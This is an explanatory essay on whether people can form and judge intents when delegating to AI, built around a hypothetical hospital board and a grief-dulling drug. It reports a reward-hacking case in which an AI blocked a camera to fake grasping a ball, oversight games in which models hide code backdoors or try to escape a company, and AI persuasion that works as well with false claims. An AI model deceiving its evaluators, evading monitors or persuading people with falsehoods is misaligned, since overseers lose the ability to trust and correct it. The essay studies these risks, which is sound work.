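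For the hospital board, much depends on who does the learning. Its members might learn a lot if they worked through the evidence on the dementia drug as Shin Jin-seo worked through his games. The patients who would take the drug, and most of the doctors who would prescribe it, are more likely to ask the system for a summary. The board might then form a considered wish that the people affected do not share or understand. A pharmacist who has stopped checking tablets by eye may also no longer notice that two of them look alike, and the board would lose an objection it used to get without asking.

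### Learning from the same source

Shin Jin-seo could test what he learned from KataGo, because bad ideas lose games. In many other areas, people don't get such clear feedback on their mistakes, and the AI system has itself learned from what people write.

Suppose people are 60% confident of a false claim, which is odds of 1.5 to 1, and a model trained on their writing repeats it. If they treat the model's agreement as independent evidence that multiplies the odds by 1.5, their confidence rises to 69%. The next model learns from what they then write, and after ten such rounds the odds are 1.5¹¹, or about 86 to 1. They are now almost 99% confident without any new evidence. If they had realised the model was repeating their own opinion, they would have stayed at 60%.

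*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) models this process formally. It defines lock-in as a whole population becoming entrenched in confident false beliefs, and attributes it to the feedback loop and excessive trust in AI. In the paper's simulations, the loop also made people's knowledge and values less diverse. In WildChat, a collection of real conversations between people and chatbots, the range of concepts narrowed around the release of new model versions, which the paper calls partial support for the hypothesis. However, a new version may also attract users with different tasks, which would change the conversations even if nobody's views had changed.

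The history of Go suggests that AI isn't to blame for every loss of variety. *Collective creativity in hybrid societies* (2026), a review of research on people and AI, reports that AI's disruption of Go openings was modest and brief when viewed against four centuries of recorded games. The variety of openings peaked in the early 1980s and was already falling before AI, as many small groups of players gave way to a few large ones. Easier sharing of information may therefore narrow people's ideas whether or not those ideas come from a machine.

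Agreement is harder to interpret when the question is what to want. Comparing several hospital boards could help show whether they already had a wish about grief, but if they had all consulted the same AI system beforehand, they might agree only because of how that system tends to describe grief. For the comparison to be very informative, some boards would have to use a different system or none.

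### From a concept to a wish

The chess and Go players wanted to win before they used AI, and the doctors wanted to find growths. These studies therefore show people getting better or worse at reaching goals they already had, but don't show anyone acquiring a new one.

The board could learn about muted grief much as the grandmasters learned from puzzles. Its members could compare interviews with bereaved patients who took the drug and those who didn't, then try to tell from new interviews which patients had taken it. If their accuracy rose, they would have learned a concept, and the board could measure the gain. But, as with Schulman's quizzes, perfect scores would not settle whether doctors should offer the drug routinely.

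Preferences can also change without people forming new concepts. If the system always described the years of memory the drug saves before mentioning grief, the members might come to favour the drug without understanding grief any better.

Among these cases, Shin Jin-seo's style comes closest to a changed preference. In Asia Today's *알파고 10년, 바둑과 AI시대를 바꾼 시간*, he says he used to favour fighting, but tried to play more like AI after seeing programs play purely to win, which struck him as creative. He also thinks players should not abandon their own style to resemble AI. In the Dong-A Ilbo interview, he explained that style still matters in the middle of a game, when a move with a 50% chance of winning and one with a 49% chance are practically equal, so the player has to decide which suits the game as a whole.

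Even this change served a goal he already had, since he could accept a style he had once disliked because it won more games. The board has no equivalent of a win rate for weighing memory against grief, so almost the whole decision resembles his choice between 50% and 49%. The evidence on concepts does not show that people who gain better ones will then form a settled wish, though optimists can fairly say that people make such choices all the time and that better concepts help them choose.

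### Whose wish is it?

Suppose the board does form a wish after months of work with the system. The wish can still be the board's own even if the system influenced it, just as people's love of music is their own when they learned it from a teacher or a friend. Optimists can argue that a wish is someone's own if they would endorse how they came to have it, knowing all about how it happened.

The test gives sensible answers in easy cases. The chief executive would be happy to learn that the blueprint had prompted her new goal. Someone who learned that a cosmic ray had caused one of their desires (Wei Dai's example) would probably distrust it. Shin Jin-seo mostly passes. He chose to study with AI, knew that it was changing his play, and set a limit on the change. But he began because he was losing to players who already studied with AI, and people who adapt to avoid falling behind may endorse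 the result less than they appear to.

Endorsing a process is different from feeling that the result is your own. *Collective creativity in hybrid societies* describes a caption-writing contest in which teams of people and language models took the top places, but the people on them felt less ownership of their work. They may well have had no objection to how they produced it.

The person endorsing the process has already been through it, and it may have changed their judgement. A board member who had taken the drug for years might endorse the way the board reached its decision because the drug had dulled the feelings that would have made her object. Asking in advance avoids this. Before the first presentation, the board could agree that a fair process would include, for example, hearing from bereaved families and from two advisers who disagree. But earlier judgements can be wrong too. Someone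 raised in a strict sect might have refused at sixteen the education they are grateful for at forty. A wish that people would endorse both before and after the process is better supported than one they would endorse only once, but if the two answers conflict, the test does not settle which should count.

The board would also need an accurate account of what had influenced it. Since the system could explain the drug honestly in several ways, it could give different members different explanations and compare their views afterwards. If their views depended on which explanation they heard, someone should tell the board, let every member hear all the explanations, and ask again. The members might then have no settled preference, but reporting that would at least be accurate.

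Some influences are invisible to each person they affect. A board member could review every conversation she had with the system, find each one fair, and sincerely endorse the view she reached. If members of several hundred other boards had similar conversations with the same model, their views might all have moved in the same direction, and she could not tell this from her own experience. To detect the shift, somebody would have to compare these boards with boards that had not used the system, while such boards still existed.

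## Can people judge work they do not understand?

Professional Go players have learned a great deal from stronger programs, but even the best players still cannot beat those programs in an even game. If AI systems keep improving, people may never understand some of their work, however well the systems explain it. Critics can argue that incremental delegation fails at that point, because people cannot want or reject something they cannot understand.

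### Humans who serve ants

In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer discussed options that a superintelligent AI might have but that people could never have imagined. Since no person can give an example of such an option, he wrote short memoirs by imaginary humans whom ants had successfully aligned with the ants' interests. He asked whether the ants would be satisfied with the result.

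In the first memoir, the humans build bridges for their colony and spear anteaters. They serve the ants loyally in the tasks that ants understand, but they have never studied anything else, so they have no idea what to do when a disease kills many colonies. In the second, the humans can do as they like, but killing anteaters is what satisfies them. So they breed anteaters on farms, release them next to the colonies and spear them, sometimes too late. The ants could not understand what an anteater farm is, even if someone tried to explain it.

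Other memoirs describe restrictions that might prevent this. If humans may only give the ants information, they can tell them where to find food but cannot explain infection. If humans may only take actions that ants would recognise, they lead infected ants away from the colony but may not make an antifungal drug, and many colonies collapse.

In the last memoir, the humans try to work out what the ants would want if they understood what humans understand. A "Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences" decides that ants would probably like to travel close to the speed of light, so they could watch other colonies develop faster. Conitzer doubted that the question is meaningful, since ants that could understand the offer would be different creatures. If the council maximised the ants' pleasure minus their pain, its decision would come mainly from human ideas about what is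 good for ants.

The ants' approval of the antifungal drug would mean something, because a colony in which fewer ants die is better by standards they already have. They have no concept of a fungus, so they would not understand how the drug worked, but they could judge the result. With the spaceships, they have no concept of the result either. An ant might walk into the ship because it smelled of food, but it would not have agreed to space travel. The anteater farms are harder to classify. The ants might notice that more anteaters were coming, but they would also see humans killing the anteaters, and could conclude that they needed the humans more than ever.

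Conitzer considered several reasons why AI might not end up as far above people as people are above ants. It might reach only the level that a very talented person could almost reach in one subject after a lifetime of study, and then people could still weigh in on decisions with enough effort and help. He thought it more plausible that language, culture and some help from AI will let human understanding keep growing. But he saw no reason to be confident that people could come to understand everything important, and noted that they still have little intuitive grasp of quantum physics a century after its invention. That example also partly supports the optimists, because physicists can test the theory's predictions and anyone can tell whether a laser works.

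The ants' position would also be less worrying if moral realism were true, meaning that there are facts about right and wrong that do not depend on anyone's opinion. Conitzer thought that people who hold this view may feel more comfortable leaving decisions to a superintelligent AI, which might discover those facts. However, an AI that followed moral facts might act in ways people did not like.

### A chief executive who cannot follow her company

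*What Success Might Look Like*, a post from the newsletter Working Through AI, describes an optimistic scenario. Alice runs a company whose AI, SuperMind, does research she cannot follow in detail. Each morning Bob, a copy of SuperMind that works as her assistant, shows her interactive models of the company's work. She asks questions for a few hours, and together they pick out the decisions she needs to make.

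The writer argued that Alice needs to know only how the work affects things she already recognises. Customers can often tell that a product is faulty without knowing how to make it, because "evaluation is usually easier than generation." When evaluation isn't easier, the AI has to help people reshape the problem until they can judge the parts that affect them. In one example, the company is building a huge facility under a mountain range. Alice doesn't understand the equipment inside, but she knows it is a data centre and can ask what it will do to people nearby.

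The post doesn't try to show that this would work with a dishonest AI. Charlie, a human who questions the company's AIs and gives them feedback, could not catch one that intended to deceive him. AIs from another company check Bob's work, and the post openly assumes that people have solved various technical and political problems. Alice could stop paying attention for a long time without anything going wrong, but the system would eventually fail if everyone did.

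Alice is better off than the ants because she gets the results in terms she knows. Most of the hospital system's decisions would probably be like hers. The grief-dulling drug is harder to judge because the board lacks words for the result, but board members are still much closer to the patients than ants are to astronauts. The patients can at least try to describe what has changed.

### Why checking can be easier than doing

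Suppose someone asks for two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,051. A person who tries each prime number in turn needs 23 divisions to find that 83 works, but a person given the answer 83 × 97 can check it with one multiplication. For much larger numbers, finding the answer may take a computer longer than anyone can wait, while checking it still takes a moment.

Checking work is not always easier than doing it. Confirming that something is present is usually easier than confirming that nothing is wrong. For example, a program may pass every test its buyer can think of and still contain a hidden instruction to misbehave on one particular input. An attacker has to write only one such instruction, but the buyer has to rule out all of them.

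Tallinn and Ngo explained in *Automating Supervision of AI Delegates* why human evaluation alone would stop being enough. Before language models became capable agents, they noted that chess and Go experts struggled to tell a program's blunders from its brilliant moves. They also described an experiment in which a person rewarded an AI for grasping a ball with a robotic claw. Like Alice, the person judged the result, but could see it only through a camera. The AI learned to place the claw between the camera and the ball, so that it falsely appeared to be holding it.

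Researchers have proposed several ways to extend what a human judge can check:

- People can break the work into parts small enough to judge one at a time. Christiano's iterated distillation and amplification relies partly on this idea.
- AI assistants can look for errors, explain technical points or imitate the judge's evaluations on cases the judge has no time to read.
- In debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, two AIs argue for opposing answers and a person decides which made the better case. One debater's gain is the other's loss, so each has a reason to expose the other's errors.

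Breaking work into parts fails when no single part contains the problem. One expert could approve the dementia drug's dose, another its trial statistics and a third its supply contract, without any of them asking whether muted grief is acceptable. Tallinn and Ngo identified two bottlenecks for debate: whether the debaters can find the flaws in a deceptive argument, and whether the judge can tell which accusations of deception are true.

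### Does help make people better judges?

In an encouraging early experiment, Bowman and colleagues (2022) found that people who talked to a chatbot answered difficult questions better than people or the chatbot did alone. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues reanalysed the data in *Confirmation bias* (2025) and found that, on questions of factual knowledge, people who had longer conversations were less likely to be right. They suggested that part of the gain may have come from many people simply answering when they knew the answer and trusting the chatbot when they didn't. That strategy works only as long as people know things that the AI does not.

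Recchia and colleagues gave 192 people questions on law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. The participants were unlikely to know the answers. Each question had two possible answers, and participants could talk to a chatbot that they knew was usually but not always right. On their own they chose correctly 55% of the time. After talking to the chatbot they reached 71%, but the chatbot alone scored 75%, so they would have done better by accepting its first answer every time.

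Half of the participants first read the chatbot's arguments for both answers. This made them more accurate when the chatbot was wrong, but not significantly more accurate overall. In a second experiment, participants researched a stronger model's answers online and became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong.

In 72 cases in the first experiment, a participant answered correctly although the chatbot's initial answer was wrong. In 40 of these, the participant had got the chatbot to contradict itself, or had pieced together the right answer by questioning it in different ways. Newer models may be harder to question than these 2023 ones, since a model that contradicts itself less gives the judge fewer clues. Recchia and colleagues also cite a 2024 review by Vaccaro and colleagues of 106 experiments, in which people working with AI typically did better than either alone when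 the people were the better judges, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

Having two AIs argue opposite sides may help judges. Khan and colleagues found in 2024 that when a single AI argued for an answer that was wrong half the time, stronger AIs made judges less accurate. But in debates, stronger debaters have sometimes made judges more accurate.

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured how oversight changes as the gap in ability widens. They had language models play four games in which an overseer tries to stop or catch an opponent. As a rough measure of general ability they used Elo ratings, a system from chess, based on how often people prefer one model's answers to another's. If an opponent is d points ahead in a game, the overseer's chance of winning is

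1/(1 + 10^(d/400)).

A model that is 400 points ahead wins ten times out of eleven. But a lead in general ability does not translate directly into a lead in each game, so the researchers fitted separate ratings for overseers and opponents. They then estimated the overseer's chance of success against a system 400 points stronger in general ability, allowing a chain of overseers, each checking a somewhat stronger successor.

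| Game | What the overseer does | Estimated success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Judges which of two debaters is right | 51.7% (guessing gives 50%) |
| Mafia | Finds the secret enemy in a group | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Finds a hidden flaw in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stops an AI from escaping a company | 9.4% |

The rates fall further as the gap grows. The effect of extra ability also depends on the game. In Debate, stronger judges did better and stronger debaters gained no advantage. In Backdoor Code, extra ability helped the attacker more than the overseer, mostly because stronger models were better at writing flaws that worked, not at hiding them.

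Splitting delegation into small steps helps only when catching a fault is easier than hiding one. Suppose the final system is 1,200 points more capable than the first overseer, and each point of general ability is worth one point in the game. Suppose also that an overseer beats an opponent of equal general ability ten times out of eleven, a 400-point head start. In a single step, the opponent is 800 points ahead and the overseer wins about 1% of the time. With six steps of 200 points each, the overseer is 200 points ahead at every step and wins each about 76% of the time. All six must succeed, so the overall chance is 0.76⁶, or about 19%, and no other number of steps does better. Without the head start, a single step succeeds about 0.1% of the time and adding steps lowers the odds. Engels and colleagues proved that one step is always best in this case.

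These figures are rough estimates from simple games. No people took part, the researchers had told the models to misbehave, and most of the hidden flaws would have been obvious to a human programmer. The figures also measure what an overseer can do when it tries. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) distinguishes this capacity from the oversight companies actually achieve, since they may skip checks to save time or money.

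All these experiments scored the judge against a known answer or a clear outcome, so they don't show how well people judge a question with no known answer, like the one about grief.

### Proofs that nobody has understood

Mathematicians can check some work almost perfectly without understanding it. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts that an unreleased model had produced, organized into 372 groups of related results. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems. Many of the proofs came with a version in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof.

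Even specialists struggled to read some of the manuscripts. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who tried to read a paper on one of his favourite problems and said that if he had received it as a journal editor, it would have gone "straight into the bin". Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at thirty manuscripts related to his field and found only seven relevant, and only one had a Lean check.

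A day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others. By late November, about 42% of the main results had a Lean version, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expected most of the results to be correct or fixable, but worried about the majority that no computer had checked.

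Lean can check a proof that nobody understands. Somebody first writes the claim in Lean, and the software then accepts a proof only if each step follows by fixed rules from the axioms or earlier results, no matter who wrote it. A person still has to read the claim and confirm that it matches what mathematicians meant. A small mistake in translation can turn a difficult claim into a different, easier one. For example, subtracting 3 from 2 in Lean gives 0 if both are natural numbers.

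The written paper also has to match the Lean version. In September, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team under Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the Lean proof did not correspond to the paper. Hansen thought the Lean code probably solved the problem, and OpenAI said its models might have found two different proofs. A mathematician who studied the paper to learn why the result was true could have been studying an argument that no computer had checked.

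Mathematicians can rely on Lean because, according to Information Age, mathematical statements are either true or false, with almost no ambiguity. Some claims about the dementia drug are also precise. A good trial could test whether the drug cuts new cases by at least 30% over ten years without raising the death rate, even if nobody knew how the drug worked. The claim that doctors should offer the drug routinely is less precise. The board could replace it with a list of conditions that any acceptable drug must meet, but the list could miss muted grief, just as a policy approved in advance could.

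Mathematicians can spot a badly translated claim because they already know what they meant. The board has no earlier meaning to compare its list with, so its considered approval has to replace the statement, and a system passes if the board approves after hearing the explanation. Lean also can't determine what a result is worth. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* notes that mathematicians still have to assess a result's assumptions and significance. Some of them suspect that the model chose some of the questions itself, because the questions seem too specific, or too contrary to expert opinion, for anyone at OpenAI to have thought of them.

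### What is approval worth?

If approval replaces the statement, it matters how easily an AI can obtain that approval. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), first released as a preprint in June, compared AI systems with skilled human persuaders. People in Britain rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed the policy by text with an AI or a person, typically for about 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again.

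The strongest human group was 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, who chose the issues and were paid to research them. They moved opinions 8.3 points further than a neutral chat did, and the AI systems moved them 4.6 points further than the debaters did. Coaching the debaters with the AI that had beaten them narrowed the gap but did not close it. Of the people who had initially opposed a policy, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a person. In a separate test, AI also did better than professional fundraisers at persuading people to give part of a real £1 bonus to charity. Compared with a neutral chat, AI increased the average gift by about 21p and the fundraisers by about 7p.

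The AI systems' advantage seems to come from the amount of information they give. They wrote 294 words per reply, compared with the debaters' 54, and made about 37 factual claims per conversation. When the researchers limited an AI to the length and speed of human replies, it made about 12 claims and did no better than the coached debaters. Inaccurate claims were associated with persuasion about as strongly as accurate ones. The share of claims that were false had almost no relation to whether people felt their partner had lied (a correlation of 0.05). Knowing more about an issue beforehand reduced the AI systems' advantage only from about 7.0 points to 5.4.

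The researchers had told the AI systems to persuade, but an honest adviser would not try to do that. The participants were also online volunteers talking to strangers, with much less at stake than a hospital board. Those who changed their minds about a policy may have done so because they learned something. But if false claims persuade as well as true ones, a change of mind is weak evidence of learning.

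Suppose, for illustration, that half of the proposals a board sees are good, and that it approves 90% of the good ones and 30% of the bad ones. An approved proposal is then good 75% of the time. If a more persuasive system raises those approval rates to 95% and 70%, an approved proposal is good only about 58% of the time. The board now approves more proposals, but each approval is weaker evidence that the proposal is good.

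The same study suggests two defences. Hackenburg and colleagues questioned many of the participants again five to ten months later. The AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The hospital board could therefore vote on a proposal, wait several months without further contact with the system, and vote again. A lasting approval would be better evidence than one given at the end of a presentation, although some members might have forgotten good reasons as well as bad ones. The board could also easily limit the length of the system's messages. But the limited AI still persuaded people about as well as the best human group, and a shorter explanation may leave out something the board needs.

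The board could also hear a second AI argue the opposite case. This makes it harder for one side to win by the sheer volume of its arguments, and in experiments by Recchia and colleagues, reading both sides helped people when the AI was wrong. But debate is supposed to favour the truth because an opponent can find the flaws in a false claim, so the better debater may win if there is no fact about what the board should want.

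### Comprehension of means, results and costs

People can have a clear intent without understanding how anyone will carry it out. A patient who wants to avoid a stroke does not need to know how a blood thinner works. For most delegation, it is enough that the people delegating understand the results and the drawbacks, and that somebody reports both accurately.

Some harms come only from the means used to reach a goal. If the hospital system's simulated patients could suffer, the board would see excellent drugs arriving and no sign of the suffering. The ants in the second memoir are in much the same position, because the harm from the anteater farms looks to them like bad luck. A principal therefore has to know whether the means include anything they would object to, which takes much less than a full explanation. Someone can understand that a factory is poisoning a river without knowing any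 chemistry, and Tallinn and Ngo thought it much easier to judge whether an AI had acted outside its task than to judge the long-term consequences of its actions. But people have to learn about such harms from a source other than whoever is causing them.

If people have no concept of the result itself, none of these methods gives them one. They can accept only proposals whose results they understand, but then they never learn what they missed. Conitzer allowed that people might settle for such a limited arrangement, as long as they acknowledged its limits. The alternative is to let the AI decide what they would have wanted, as the council does for the ants, and then the decision would no longer rest on any intent of their own.

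The grief-dulling drug does not force that choice, since people already know what grief is and can learn from patients what having less of it is like. The board could responsibly approve the drug without understanding how it protects memory, but it would need to understand what the drug does to grief, because grief is part of what patients would be giving up.

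## Did social and moral norms catch up with earlier technologies?

The hospital board might need years to learn what muted grief is like and decide whether to accept it. Whole societies have also used technologies before they had a settled view of them, and optimists can fairly point out that people usually worked something out. Norm lag is the time between a technology's arrival and a settled public rule or moral view about its use. Past lags show how long people take to form such views and who gets hurt in the meantime. It is harder to tell whether people ended up with a view they would have wanted at the start.

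### Why norms fall behind

The best-known version of the idea that norms lag behind technology is "cultural lag", which the American sociologist William Ogburn described in 1922. He thought that parts of a culture can depend on each other but change at different speeds, causing a period of "maladjustment". The encyclopedia entry *Cultural Lag* gives his classic example, in which cars became much faster before road builders adapted to them. Ogburn also studied industrial accidents. Accidents in American factories were injuring large numbers of workers by the 1870s, but most states passed laws to compensate them only after 1910.

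According to *Theoretical inertia in American sociology*, the idea stayed popular into the 1950s, although critics called it subjective. An observer can measure how far roads have fallen behind cars because people agree about what roads are for. But to say that morality has fallen behind a grief-dulling drug, an observer has to know which moral view people should eventually reach, and there may be no such view.

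David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, explained in 1980 why lags are hard to shorten. According to Genus and Stirling's *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, he argued that people can control a technology easily while it is new, but don't yet know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time they know, control has become "costly and slow". Genus and Stirling think researchers often cite this dilemma without engaging with Collingridge's remedies. He recommended decisions that people can correct later, several technical options instead of one, and many small units instead of a few large ones. His approach is close to incremental delegation. A hospital network that followed his advice might offer the dementia drug at two hospitals and keep paying for research on a rival treatment.

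More recently, philosophers have asked how technology unsettles morality. Swierstra (2013), in *Nanotechnology and Technomoral Change*, argues that people mostly follow moral routines without noticing them. When a new technology disturbs a routine, people start arguing, and they may or may not settle on a new one. Technology can reveal the consequences of an action, as X-rays helped to do for smoking, or it can hide them. It can also give people a choice about things they once had to accept. Once parents can test embryos for a disability, declining the test becomes a decision that others may ask them to justify. The grief-dulling drug would likewise make mourning partly a choice. If a widow refused it, her employer might ask why she needed time off.

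Hopster, Arora and colleagues (2022), in *Pistols, pills, pork and ploughs*, looked at changes in norms across whole societies. They suggest that pistols helped to end duelling in Britain because men who had never learned to fence could now take part, so duels became less useful to aristocrats as a mark of rank. Activists sometimes support a technology to change a norm, as Margaret Sanger did when she helped to fund research on the contraceptive pill. A technology can also hold norms in place for a very long time. Ploughs made it more efficient for men to work the fields, and societies that traditionally farmed with them still have somewhat less equal gender norms than others, even after researchers allow for many other differences.

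John Danaher and Henrik Sætra compiled a list of mechanisms through which technology changes morality, including new options, lower costs, new relationships and shifts in power. *Conceptual Mediation in Technomoral Change* (2025), a reply to them, adds that technology changes morality through concepts, such as "brain death". None of these mechanisms guarantees a new norm. Hopster and colleagues note that a technology can undermine an old norm without a clear replacement emerging.

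### Ventilators and the definition of death

After a polio epidemic in Copenhagen in 1952, hospitals increasingly used mechanical ventilators, which push air into the lungs of patients who cannot breathe. Some patients showed no brain activity, but their hearts kept beating. Nickel, Kudina and van de Poel (2022), in *Moral Uncertainty in Technomoral Change*, traced how doctors dealt with them. In 1955 the neurologist C. Miller Fisher said that "we had no language to describe them". Two years later, anaesthesiologists asked Pope Pius XII for guidance, and he replied that defining death was up to doctors. One American newspaper took this to mean that doctors could do everything possible to keep such patients alive, while another took it to mean that they could withdraw artificial support.

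Transplant surgery made the question more urgent. Surgeons agreed that a donor must be dead before they removed an organ such as the heart, but participants at a 1966 symposium disagreed about whether to redefine death, and some warned against doing so just to make transplants easier. In 1968 a committee at Harvard Medical School, made up mostly of doctors, proposed criteria for recognising a permanently non-functioning brain and said that doctors should treat patients who met the criteria as dead. Hospitals adopted the criteria quickly, and Kansas passed the first state law recognising brain death in 1970. A model act of around 1981, which most US states adopted in some form, defined death as the irreversible loss of either circulation and breathing or all functions of the entire brain.

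At first, people firmly wanted doctors neither to abandon living patients nor to take vital organs from them, but they had no settled view on whether a patient with a beating heart and no brain function was alive. Nickel and colleagues stress that the factual and moral questions were hard to separate, and that a new concept helped people deal with both. The hospital board would need a similar concept for muted grief.

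Meanwhile, families sat beside patients without knowing whether to mourn them, and surgeons had to judge for themselves. In May 1968, surgeons in Richmond, Virginia, removed the heart of Bruce Tucker, a Black labourer with a severe head injury, without his family's consent. His brother sued, and a jury sided with the surgeons in 1972. By then, doctors could cite the Harvard criteria as a standard.

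### IVF

In vitro fertilisation (IVF) joins an egg and sperm outside the body. The first baby conceived this way, Louise Brown, was born in England in July 1978. In 1982 the British government appointed a committee, chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock, to consider what the law should allow. The committee recommended in 1984 that the government set up a licensing authority and ban research on embryos more than 14 days after fertilisation. Parliament made both recommendations law in the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act of 1990.

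Parliament had nearly chosen the opposite in 1985, when the House of Commons voted by 238 to 66 for a bill to ban embryo research, but the bill ran out of time. In 1990 the Commons voted by 364 to 193 to allow the research. Opponents had only 45 fewer votes than in 1985, while supporters had 298 more, so most of the change came from MPs who had not voted against research the first time. Some of them may have come to a view in between. Scientists had campaigned hard, and a few days before the 1990 vote, researchers reported pregnancies from embryos they had tested to avoid a genetic disease. It is hard to tell how much MPs had learned and how much they were responding to a well-timed campaign.

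Infertile couples knew what they wanted, but people had no settled view of an embryo in a dish, which hardly anyone had needed to think about before. Before the Act, women went through a procedure that usually failed, and clinics worked under voluntary rules. The Act kept sperm and egg donors anonymous, which became a problem when some of the people conceived from their donations grew up and wanted to know who the donors were. Britain ended anonymity for new donors in 2005. When Warnock's committee met, most of those affected were children, not yet born, or unaware of how they were conceived.

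### Recombinant DNA

In 1973, Stanley Cohen, Herbert Boyer and their colleagues put genes from one organism into bacteria, which then copied them. Scientists call the combined genetic material recombinant DNA. Some biologists feared that bacteria carrying genes from a cancer-causing virus might escape from a laboratory. In July 1974, a group led by Paul Berg asked scientists around the world to postpone certain experiments. In February 1975, about 140 researchers, with a few lawyers and journalists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and agreed that most of the work could resume with precautions matched to the risk. The US National Institutes of Health, which funded much of this research, issued guidelines in June 1976.

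Scientists made most of these decisions themselves, although some local residents also had a say. In July 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, where Harvard is based, suspended the riskier experiments and asked a group of residents with no training in the field to study them. After several months of hearings, the group recommended that the work go ahead with extra precautions. This is encouraging for the hospital board, since it suggests that laypeople can learn enough in half a year to judge a technical proposal. But the residents already knew they did not want an epidemic, and only had to judge how likely one was.

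Nobody has traced an outbreak to the experiments, and the National Institutes of Health began to relax its guidelines within a few years. The Asilomar organisers had deliberately left out the ethics of altering human genes. In 2018, 45 years after the first experiments, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose genes he had edited when they were embryos. Other scientists condemned him immediately, and a Chinese court sent him to prison in 2019. Most scientists agreed that he had gone too far, but people had still not settled whether anyone should ever create gene-edited babies.

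### Leaded petrol

In 1921 Thomas Midgley, an engineer at General Motors, found that adding a lead compound to petrol stopped engines from knocking, and leaded petrol went on sale in 1923. Doctors already knew that lead was poisonous, and in October 1924 five workers died after exposure to the additive at a plant in New Jersey. The US Surgeon General held a conference in 1925, but the experts he then appointed found no good grounds for a ban and recommended further research. The government left that research largely to the industry for the next four decades.

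In the 1960s the geochemist Clair Patterson argued that ordinary people carried far more lead in their bodies than was natural. The US began to reduce the lead in petrol in the 1970s, partly because it ruined the catalytic converters that new cars needed, and banned it in fuel for road vehicles from 1996. Algeria became the last country to stop selling leaded petrol for cars in July 2021. The United Nations Environment Programme, which had campaigned for the worldwide phase-out, estimated that it would prevent more than 1.2 million premature deaths a year. Even if that estimate is ten times too high, this lag was by far the most harmful of the four.

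Norms also took the longest to catch up with leaded petrol, although nobody ever wanted their children breathing poison. People lacked evidence about small doses and the power to act on it against companies that profited from the additive. *Social Control of Technological Risks* argues that the tension between knowledge and control is deeper than Collingridge's version suggests. Leaded petrol is a good example, because the industry that controlled the product also paid for most of the research, so waiting did not produce the evidence people needed. Collingridge's remedy of keeping options open could have helped, since engineers knew in the 1920s that blending petrol with alcohol also reduced knocking.

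Quick action therefore doesn't depend only on whether people know what they want. But where they didn't know, as with brain death and embryos, the delay was at least a decade, even though nobody had much financial reason to confuse the question.

### How do these lags compare with AI?

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures the length of task that a model can complete 50% of the time, based on how many hours a skilled person would need. Its *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) estimated that this length had doubled every 89 days since 2024. Other estimates of the doubling time are a little longer. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, gave 4.2 months for tasks that models complete 80% of the time, and Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) gave roughly four months.

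The table shows how many four-month doublings would fit into each lag if the trend lasted.

| Technology | Arrival | Rule | Lag | Four-month doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | 1973 | US guidelines, 1976 | 3 years | 9 |
| IVF | 1978 | UK Act, 1990 | 12 years | 36 |
| Ventilators | 1952 | Harvard criteria, 1968 | 16 years | 48 |
| Leaded petrol | 1923 | US ban for road vehicles, 1996 | 73 years | 219 |

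These figures are illustrations, not forecasts, because no trend like this can continue for 36 doublings. That many doublings would multiply the length of a task by about 69 billion, turning a 16-hour task into one of about 550 million years of full-time work. METR also says its current tests are unreliable above 16 hours, so even the present rate is uncertain.

The three-year lag is more informative. Nine doublings would turn a 16-hour task into one of about 8,200 hours, or four years of full-time work. Even if people agreed on a norm for today's AI agents as fast as biologists agreed on rules for recombinant DNA, agents might be doing very different work by then. This was less of a problem in the earlier cases. For example, the IVF that Parliament regulated in 1990 was still recognisably the procedure that had produced Louise Brown.

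Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard, is optimistic enough to think that humanity could survive a superintelligence that did not share its aims. Yet he wrote in *Six Thoughts on AI Safety* that people cannot rely on existing institutions alone to make AI safe, because those institutions adapt more slowly than the technology advances. His example is commercial aviation, where the rate of passenger deaths took 50 years to fall by a factor of about 100, halving roughly every seven and a half years, even though passengers, airlines and regulators all wanted fewer crashes.

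However, the length of task an AI can do is a poor measure of how much work it creates for public morality. A longer task may raise no new moral question, and the work depends on how often such questions arise and how long each takes to settle. Little's law, which gave the number of questions open with a single reviewer, applies here too. If one question as hard as IVF arises each year and takes 12 years to settle, about 12 are open at any time, which a country can probably manage. If AI raises the rate to ten a year and each question still takes 12 years, about 120 are open. If committees, journalists and voters can't deal with that many at once, each question will take longer to settle.

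Barak also expects the economic and social effects of AI to arrive significantly later than its technical abilities, which would give people more time. AI could save time too, for example by drafting a committee's report or finding evidence for it. But Britain changed its rule on donor anonymity partly because donor-conceived children had grown up and could say what they wanted, and AI could not have sped that up.

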